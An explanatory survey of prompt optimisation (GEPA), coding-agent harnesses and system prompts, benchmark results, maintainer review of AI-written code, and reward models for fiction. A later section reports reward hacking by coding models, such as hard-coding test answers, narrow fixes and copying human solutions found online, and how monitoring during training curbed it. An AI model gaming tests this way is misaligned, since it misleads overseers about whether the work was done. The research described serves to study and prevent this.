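Automatic prompt search applies selection to the instructions instead of the answers. A program proposes prompts, tries each one on example tasks, scores the results and keeps the best. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method of this kind whose name is short for "Genetic-Pareto". It works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a way to score the outputs. GEPA divides the examples into a learning set and a validation set.
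2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool. It considers prompts that have the best score so far on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on many.
3. The model attempts a few learning tasks with that prompt. GEPA records the working, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. A language model reads the record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
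5. The model attempts the same tasks with the new prompt. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.
6. When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The selection rule in step 2 keeps prompts that are unusually good at a few tasks, because they may contain a useful idea. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3-8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average, while a version that always revised the current best prompt gained 6.1.

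Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning by GRPO. GRPO reduces each attempt to one number, whereas GEPA can also use the text of an error message. The results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, were:

| Task | Starting prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
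| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO trained only a small set of added parameters, but full training gave a similar result. The comparison covers one 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that prompt search can replace the much larger training runs behind commercial products.

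The biggest gains came where the starting prompt left out information the model needed. In the HotpotQA system, the model writes a second search query after a first search has returned some documents. The starting prompt for this step read "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The prompt that GEPA found for GPT-4.1 Mini specified that the new query should look for documents the first search had missed, which was hard to infer from the original wording. A competition maths question, by contrast, already contains everything needed to solve it. Prompt search gained only three to five points on the two maths benchmarks, and on AIME, training the model gained more.

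GEPA does not help every model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six search methods on chess puzzles. GEPA had the highest median gain, but it improved only six of the eight models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no gain from four families of search method on strong reasoning models. In three of its five unrestricted runs, the search ended with a worse prompt.

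Evidence on reusing the prompts is also mixed. Prompts GEPA found for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts it found for GPT-4.1 Mini. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that the advantage of such prompts often disappears on another benchmark or model.

All of these methods need a score, so prompt tuning is easiest to automate on checkable tasks. Those are also the tasks on which developers can train a model in advance. Where they have done so thoroughly, the search may find little left to improve, which would explain the results in *Compile as Hypothesis*. The main exceptions are tasks like the second HotpotQA search, which have a score but depend on details of one system that the model's developer never saw.

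Bad wording can still lower the score of a model trained against checks. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025. The prompt it found kept the original instructions but mixed in trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, and the score fell from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, so much of the loss may have come from formatting rather than mathematics.

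A model judge can supply a score where no automatic check exists. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a search in which a judge compares the outputs of two prompts and the winner advances. The judge's accuracy varied widely across 16 reasoning tasks, and a stronger judge made fewer mistakes. The researchers could count the mistakes because those tasks had known answers. If a developer used the same method for short stories, the search would find a prompt whose stories the judge favored, and only human readers could show whether people liked them too.

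### Agents that had a score and still needed better instructions

Experiments by Fulcrum, a group that studies AI agents, show that careful prompting still helps an agent that has access to a score. Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes tasks in which the agent searches for a good prompt. It writes a prompt, a second model uses the prompt to write poems, and a judge model scores the poems against a rubric that the agent cannot see. The agent can request a limited number of scores before it submits a final prompt. On Fulcrum's scale, 0 matches poems written without guidance and 1 matches poems written with the rubric in view.

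In follow-up experiments in June 2026, the group changed the agent's instructions and harness but not the model, which in most runs was Claude Opus 4.6. The best combination roughly doubled the agent's results at every budget. Part of the gain came from a short note saying that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible. With GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,000 scores, this note alone raised the result from 0.13 to 0.41. The other effective change was to replace the agent each time it submitted a prompt with a fresh one, which received the previous agent's summary and files.

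Demanding more effort worked less well. When the harness responded to every submission with an instruction to work harder, the agent wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half its budget left on average. When the harness required the agent to spend 95% of the budget, the agent used up the remainder by rescoring old prompts in large batches.

This is a counterexample to the idea that users need prompting least where a score exists. The agents received feedback from the same judge that would mark their final work, yet they reached only about half of what the same model could achieve. A score doesn't show how much better the next attempt could be, and the agents tended to stop too early.

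The result has two limits. The note included a rough figure for the best achievable score, which someone with a new problem would not know. A high score also meant only that the poems fitted a hidden rubric, not that readers would enjoy them. Apart from that figure, nothing in the note or the handover between agents was specific to poetry, so a developer could build both into a harness once and users would not have to do it themselves.

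## What coding products supply so that users need not

Coding products contain many instructions that users once had to type. Someone using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can write "fix the failing login test" and leave the software to find the code, change it, run the test and try again if it fails. OpenAI publishes the system prompt it recommends for this work, so we can trace such a request to see which part of the product replaces which instruction.

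### One request, step by step

Suppose the test fails because a customer who registered with a capital letter in her email address cannot log in when she types it in lowercase. The steps below are invented, based on the prompt and tools in OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.3-Codex. The last column shows what a user with only a chat window would have had to write.

| Step | What happens in the product | What the user would once have written |
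|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Codex places standing instructions before the request. They tell the model to gather context, make the change, test it and continue without further prompting. | "Don't just explain the problem. Fix it, and don't stop halfway." |
| Project file | Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md and inserts their contents. One gives the command that runs the tests. | "We run our tests with this command, and these are our conventions." |
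| File search | The model searches the project for "login" and opens the test and the code behind it. | "Here are the two files you need," followed by their contents. |
| Edit | The model changes one line with a patching tool. The system prompt forbids it to undo the user's own changes. | "Change only what you have to, and show me where the new line goes." |
| Test run | The model runs the test, which fails again. The edit converts the typed address to lower case but not the stored one. | "Tell me how to test this." |
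| Error message | The harness adds the test's output to the conversation. | "It still fails. Here is the error," followed by the pasted text. |
| Retry | The model corrects the second line and runs the test again. It passes. | "Try again." |
| Report | The model explains the cause and names the files it changed. | "Tell me what you changed and why." |

In a coding product, the harness inserts the project file, gives the model a command line and returns error messages. The system prompt instructs the model to persist and sets the form of its report. Training supplies much of the rest. OpenAI trained its Codex models to use a particular patching tool and to follow AGENTS.md closely, and it recommends that developers who build their own harness copy the tool exactly.

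Somebody still has to write the AGENTS.md file, though only once per project. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex suggests including a goal, the relevant context, any constraints, and a "done when" condition in a prompt. The five-word login request contains both the goal and the condition, because the user has named a test that must pass. The model can find the context by searching, and AGENTS.md supplies the constraints.

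OpenAI adds that Codex can test and correct its own work only if it has criteria for a good result. If a user asked it to improve a short story, Codex could still find and edit the file and report back, but it would have no test to run.

### How instructions moved out of the prompt

In April 2025, developers still wrote out much of this procedure. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-4.1, described in the blog post *GPT-5.6's New Prompting Guide* (2026), set out an eight-step workflow. It told the model to plan before using a tool, reflect afterwards and run tests after changing code, and reminded it several times not to give up. By August, OpenAI's advice for GPT-5 had shifted towards how much the model should do on its own and when it should stop or ask.

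OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (September 2025) attributes the next change to training. Because OpenAI trained this model specifically for coding, the model already followed many practices that developers used to request, and adjusting the prompt would more often mean removing guidance than adding it. The recommended system prompt used about 40% as many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) as GPT-5's. OpenAI dropped the section on planning, for example, because it had trained the model to plan well. Some old instructions had become harmful. Asking the model to announce what it was about to do was likely to make it stop before finishing the task.

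Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company later made a larger cut, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Many of the old rules had guarded against the worst mistakes of earlier models. For example, Anthropic replaced a rule against writing code comments by default, which was wrong for some projects, with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

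The 80% figure overstates how much the model had learned to do without being told, because Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Instructions for reviewing and verifying code went into "skills", files that the model opens when it needs them, and advice about tools went into the tool descriptions. Anthropic also deleted repetitions. It does not give separate figures for these changes. They make little difference to users, who did not have to write any of this text.

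OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's internal coding-agent evaluations. They also reduced token use by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these figures directional and expects them to vary with the work.

The improvement suggests that some of the old instructions were lowering the score, since removing merely unnecessary ones would have saved money without changing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* offers a reason: older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed help staying on track, and with a newer model this can add noise or narrow its search for a solution. Anthropic found a related problem in its own use of Claude Code, where the system prompt, the skills and the user's request sometimes gave conflicting instructions about comments and documentation.

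The trend has not gone only one way. The prompt in OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.3-Codex is longer than the one from September 2025, with new sections on persistence, exploring the code and the quality of the implementation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that the newer model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, and gives developers several paragraphs of instructions to make it finish the job. It also suggests instructions on reusing existing code and keeping it readable. Developers still write new instructions to correct the habits of new models, but they now usually find the problems before users do.

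### Why the companies could cut safely

Both companies had evaluation scores they could check. OpenAI recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and running the same evaluations after each change. If the score falls, the developer can restore what was removed. A company with a fiction-writing product could delete "avoid clichés" just as easily, but it would need readers, or a model it trusted to judge fiction, to find out whether the stories had become worse.

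A finding of "no measurable loss" depends on how small a loss the evaluation can detect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) calculated this for tests of coding harnesses. A test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of tasks in its evaluations, so they could have missed a small loss. They would also have missed any harm to qualities they didn't score.

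Liu and Han provide some independent support. They ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, from before Anthropic cut the prompt, and in the current version. The number of tasks it solved differed by at most one. With only 45 tasks, this is evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. The comparison also includes every other change to the product during that year, so a gain from one change could have hidden a loss from another.

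### What the ARC-AGI-3 results show about harnesses

The software around a model still matters, even when prompts are shorter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Replacing September's GPT-6 Astra with the newer model added 7.6 points on the standard setup, while changing the setup added nearly 30.

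OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after investigating the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see what it had recently done but not why, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The two settings that tripled the score kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of dropping them. They also cut the amount of text the model wrote to about one-sixth.

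ARC Prize's September results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. Developers can set how much reasoning the model does before it acts. With the standard harness, lowering this setting from "max" to "low" reduced the score from 62.7% to 17.5%. With the adapted harness, the same change lowered the score only from 98.6% to 98.0%. Once the software preserved the earlier reasoning, the model needed much less new reasoning at each move. A user could ask the model to keep fuller notes, but no prompt can restore reasoning that the harness has deleted.

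The adapted settings are the ones OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-5.6 with both features. The standard harness put the model in conditions unlike those of its training, while Codex users get the better conditions by default. The standard score is therefore useful for comparing models under equal conditions but a poor guide to what a customer will get. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could create a parity problem, which he accepts as long as ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

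### Coding with a minimal harness

Coding differs because even very simple coding harnesses usually keep a record of the work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, and 63.7% with its developer's own, a gap of about 11 points. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74.2% and 76.2%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gained about 29 points from the best public harness. We would expect this pattern if models had absorbed what harnesses used to supply, but the comparisons involve different companies and harnesses, and stronger models have less room to improve.

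Two studies from October 2026 made more careful comparisons by running the same models in several harnesses. Liu and Han used SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of their runs without changing anything, to see how much scores vary by chance. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used 642 tasks from a newer benchmark after repairing or removing faulty ones. In both studies, mini-SWE-agent gave the model a command line and no other tool. The other harnesses added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged where Liu and Han ran a combination twice:

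| Model | Benchmark | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 97.5 | not tested | 97.7 | 96.0 |
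| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6 | not tested | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 89.9 | not tested | 91.6 | 84.1 |

The SWE-bench rows leave out the 45 hardest tasks, which Liu and Han tested separately. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of them with mini-SWE-agent, 38 with OpenCode, and 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code.

The minimal harness comes within about two points of the best one in every row and sends far less text. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool descriptions, which go to the model at every step, at about 800 tokens for mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 for OpenCode and 16,600 for Claude Code. They used GLM-5.3-Flash, so the Claude Code figure may not reflect the shortened prompt Anthropic made for its newest models.

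Changing the harness also altered individual results about as often as chance did. On the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han typically saw 13% of outcomes change when they ran the same combination again, 13% when they switched harnesses, and 26% when they switched models. Dan and colleagues similarly found that the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the choice of harness explained 0.3%. Both figures are small because most of the variation came from the tasks themselves and from chance.

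OpenCode's low score with Qwen3.8-27B is one of the exceptions, and seems to come partly from responses that reached the maximum length. Claude Code asked the model to continue after such a response, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Many chat users have had to supply the same instruction themselves by typing "continue". When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

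With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A developer therefore can't assume that the best harness for one model will be best for another.

Harnesses can differ much more in cost than in success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to about 40, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. All three harnesses had nearly the same system prompt, so the study mainly compared their tools and handling of history, not the wording of instructions.

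Other researchers have found much larger differences in success rates. *Position* (2026), a paper criticising current coding benchmarks, reports gaps of 20 points or more between harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Liu and Han cite two further studies with spreads of 23.8 and 27.4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, since ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 6 points. But in the study with the widest spread, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Some of these gaps therefore reflect how well researchers connected the harnesses to the benchmark, which matters to anyone building an agent but much less to someone who buys a finished product.

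Even a minimal harness like mini-SWE-agent would let the model in the login example search the files, run the test, read the error message and try again, all through the command line. That loop may be more valuable than the specialised tools or the long prompt. Dan and colleagues found that the odds of a model having solved a task were roughly twice as high if it ran tests after its last edit, after allowing for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. This doesn't prove that testing caused the success, since a model that is already close to a solution may be more likely to reach a final test. But the association held for all three models they studied, and none of them needed a user to ask for the test.

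## The parts of programming that tests do not check

A coding agent can run tests to find out whether its change works, but it learns very little from them about whether the code will be easy to maintain or the web page pleasant to look at. So in programming, unlike in fiction, we can see whether the same model in the same harness does better on the parts of its work that tests can check than on the parts that are a matter of judgement.

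### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to accept. They can reject a change that passes every test, for example because it lacks documentation or repeats code already in the project. METR has twice studied how often AI-written code would fail this kind of review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average. The table gives the share of attempts with each problem:

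| Problem | Passed the tests (4 attempts) | Failed the tests (11 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

Attempts that passed the tests usually worked, but they had most of the other problems about as often as attempts that failed them. Four attempts are too few to establish a rate. METR also notes that both projects have much higher standards than most software.

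In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 changes written by people, which the projects had merged years before. They did not know which changes were written by models and which by people.

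The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. These adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Before the adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI changes that had passed the tests was roughly a third to a half.

A lower acceptance rate proves little by itself, because an accepted change had to pass both the tests and the review. The human changes are a better comparison, because they had passed the same tests and maintainers accepted more of them. But the programmers had usually been able to revise their changes after feedback, while the models had one attempt. METR therefore warns against treating the result as a contest between people and AI.

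The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. So some rejections were for errors that the tests had missed, not for style. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly more acceptable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, so models can get better at what tests don't check. METR estimates that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only the best models of their time.

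METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining quality problems, although it did not test this. If METR is right, part of the difference comes from prompts that don't bring out what the models can already do.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a check

Some of these standards can be checked once somebody writes them down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers turned their standards into grading criteria for 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. For example, the grading program checks whether an agent has written useful tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

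In one task, the agent must send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. This solution fails the maintainer's criteria, though it would pass a test of the program's current output. The prompt included the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but they did not cover this point.

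Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 45.5%, on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, excluding the hardest ones. We can't attribute the whole difference to taste, because FrontierCode has different tasks and its criteria include correctness. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

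Cognition finds that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but are weaker at inferring what nobody has specified. In one of its examples, a user mentions a bug in one part of a program, and a related part has the same bug. A test could easily check for the second bug, so the difficulty is that the user did not mention it. FrontierCode combines unstated requirements with uncheckable ones, so it is a good test of an agent's usefulness but a less exact test of Karpathy's and Wei's explanation.

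### Visual design

Tests can check whether the buttons on a web page work, but people judge how the page looks. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 can build complex web applications but may fall back on generic designs without guidance. To prevent this, it supplies a style prompt of more than 200 words that asks for distinctive fonts, a consistent colour theme, layered backgrounds and a few well-chosen animations. The prompt forbids the fonts Inter and Roboto, and especially purple gradients on white.

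The prompt also warns the model that it still tends to choose Space Grotesk, a less common font. Banning familiar choices can therefore replace one default with another.

OpenAI gives similar advice for the newer GPT-6.2. It says that developers who need a particular look for an interface should specify the images and typography, including the exact typeface if it matters. It also suggests giving the model a reference picture, because some details are hard to describe in words. In its sample prompt, OpenAI tells the model to remove decorative numbering, filler badges and redundant headings.

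Models need much less guidance on correctness. Anthropic suggests adding one sentence that asks the model to verify its answer before finishing, and says this reliably catches errors in code and mathematics. For Claude Opus 5, it tells developers to delete that sentence, because the model checks its work unprompted and the instruction can make it check too much.

This contrast fits the explanation, but guides are weak evidence because they only record what companies advise. Anthropic does not publish scores with and without its style prompt. Its guide also contains more than 100 words of instructions to stop models from writing code that works only for the tests.

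Developers can train for visual design with an approximate check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model judge that scores web pages against a checklist averaging 26 items. Functions and content account for 57% of the items, and visual quality and layout for 26%. The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human reviewers did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people in only 34–41% of comparisons between two pages.

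The Qwen Team then built a judge that opens each page in a browser, clicks buttons and fills in forms. When the team trained a model on the attempts the judge chose as the best of four, the model's score in the company's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The judge checks behaviour as well as appearance, so the improvement may not be purely visual.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

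A test tries a program on particular inputs, so a model can sometimes pass it without solving the problem. Suppose a test for a sorting function checks that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A model could hard-code the answer by writing a function that returns 1, 2, 3 for that list and fails on every other list.

A narrow fix is less obvious. In the login example, a model could make the login page ignore capital letters, as the test requires, but leave the same bug in the password reset page. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. RLVR can reinforce them because it rewards any solution that passes the tests.

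Better tests can block particular tricks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes a Lua interpreter, a program that runs other programs written in Lua. If the tests only checked that each Lua program ran to the end, an interpreter could pass by ignoring every failed check inside those programs, so the benchmark includes programs that must stop with an error. In software upgrade tasks, the benchmark reads the version number from the running application, because an agent could edit the number in a file.

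Researchers have also built benchmarks to measure this cheating. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes two. ImpossibleBench gives agents instructions that contradict the tests, so a pass suggests that the agent put passing the tests ahead of following the instructions. SpecBench compares scores on visible tests of single features with scores on hidden tests that combine those features.

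The Qwen Team measured how common such behaviour was during training. An automated reviewer found overfitting to the visible tests, the category closest to hard-coded answers and narrow fixes, in 30% of the Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at coding tasks. The overfitted attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so overfitting did not clearly help the model pass. Difficult tasks may have led the model both to overfit and to fail.

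The model retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed.

Hiding the tests makes hard-coding much more difficult, because the model doesn't know which answers to write in. METR hid the tests in its 2025 study and found no hard-coded answers in the attempts it reviewed. But several agents found the human solution on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, and METR had to exclude those attempts. Better tests would not have detected the copying, since a copied solution is usually correct.

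The Qwen Team therefore monitored how the model worked. During training, a program read the model's commands, web requests and edits, and penalised it for actions such as searching for the original fix. The table shows the results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, as percentages of all attempts:

| Result | Trained without monitoring | Trained with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a detected shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
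| Passed, with no detected shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| All passes | 68.8 | 61.1 |

The drop from 28.6% to 0.6% came from monitoring the work, not improving the tests. The total pass rate also fell by nearly eight points, so a developer looking only at that number would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse.

Shortcuts that the monitor missed count as honest work in both columns of the table. The monitor also mainly looked for copied solutions, so the table doesn't show how much hard-coding declined. In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team removed training tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match the tests. Scores rose on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on a third, but the team did not measure the effect on cheating.

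Tests can also be too strict, as in the Terminal-Bench example. OpenAI points out that programmers on open-source projects write tests to check one specific change.

Training a model against imperfect tests can therefore create work for the user. In its prompt against hard-coding, Anthropic asks for a solution that works for all valid inputs and tells the model to report a faulty test instead of working around it. Both instructions would be less necessary if the model had been trained against perfect tests.

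### What a perfectly trained model would still need to know

Comparing parts of the same task rules out many other explanations for a difference in quality, but a model may still lack information rather than ability. Projects can have conflicting conventions. OpenAI's sample coding prompt for GPT-6.2 tells the model to skip new tests unless the user asks for them, the project requires them or they would catch a specific error that existing tests miss. The project with the warning messages in FrontierCode tells contributors to add or edit tests unless they are sure that existing ones cover the change. METR's reviewers counted inadequate tests as a fault.

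If half of all users want extra tests and half don't, no single default can satisfy more than half. If users were evenly divided among 20 typefaces, the best default would satisfy 5%. More training can't raise those limits, though it can make a model better at finding out what a particular user wants. A coding agent can learn many conventions from the existing code or an AGENTS.md file, but not preferences that nobody has recorded.

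Maintainers also don't agree on a single standard. In METR's 2026 study, they rejected 32% of the human-written changes, all of which their own projects had previously accepted. METR attributes part of this to subjective judgement, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. A model that wrote changes as good as the human ones would fail this review about one time in three.

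Some software work is hard to check for reasons unrelated to taste. Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, considers changing how a busy database stores its records while people are using it. Whether a step is safe depends on the traffic and the state of other systems at that moment. Each attempt can take hours and puts a real service at risk, so a model can't practise thousands of times. Engineers partly solve this by releasing a change to a small share of users and comparing the results before expanding the release. Beckett also notes that companies publish little about this work, but argues from examples and does not measure how models perform.

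Correctness is a common problem even where checks exist. The Qwen Team analysed conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, using a model to label more than 535,000 exchanges. Of the exchanges after the opening requests, 20% contained negative feedback. Errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of that feedback, and misunderstandings of the request for 21.1%. Better tests might help developers reduce the errors, but a test written for the wrong request can't resolve a misunderstanding.

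A prompt can therefore describe a habit, such as running the tests before finishing, or supply a fact, such as which typeface the company uses. A developer can train a model to have the habit, but even a well-trained model needs to be told the fact if it has no other way to find it.

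## How models are trained to write without an automatic check

No program can pick the best of eight short stories, so developers use a reward model's prediction of which one people would prefer in place of a test result.

### Learning a score from people's choices

A reward model learns from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Comparisons avoid a problem with marks out of ten, where two readers may agree about which story is better but use the scale differently.

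From these choices, the model learns to give each text a single score, r. The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If story A scores 2 and story B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The training program compares each prediction with the choice people made and calculates a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

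Only differences between scores matter, so a score on its own doesn't show whether a story is good. The formula also puts every text on one scale. If half of all readers love an experimental story and the other half love a conventional one, the two stories get equal scores, just as they would if no reader had a preference.

### How often judges agree with people

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge fiction. They paired stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. Votes depend on more than quality, so they used only pairs in which the preferred story was posted later and had less time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the preferred story was originally the longer one in 65% of pairs.

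They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones, along with general-purpose models that had no training on these comparisons:

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Best trained reward model | 78% |
| Trained judge that explains its choice first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
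| Coin toss | 50% |

The untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

The 78% figure applies to stories much like those in the training set. Fein and colleagues also had a trained reward model rank stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written for 40 prompts. In a test with 46 people, they preferred its highest-ranked story to its lowest-ranked one only 56.4% of the time. On four of five other sets of comparisons, mostly between machine-written or edited drafts, the best reward model's accuracy was within four percentage points of chance.

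The Reddit votes also reflect the tastes of one forum. In a separate analysis, detailed inner thoughts counted in a story's favour and sustained first-person narration counted against it. Few critics would accept a general rule against sustained first-person narration.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used professional screenwriters instead. On 500 pairs of story continuations, the paper's trained judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size.

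Li and colleagues' judge writes an analysis before it chooses. In LitBench, Fein and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy. The difference may come from the training. Fein and colleagues trained their judge to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations. Li and colleagues started in a similar way but then rewarded the judge for reaching the correct verdict, which added 5.2 points. Developers can automatically check a judge's verdict against a recorded choice, so they can train a judge this way even when they can't train the writer this way.

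### Why training has to stop early

An imperfect judge can still be useful, because training averages over many judgements. But training also leads the model to write more of whatever scores well, including texts that score well only because the judge is wrong. Eventually the score rises while the writing gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which is a form of reward hacking.

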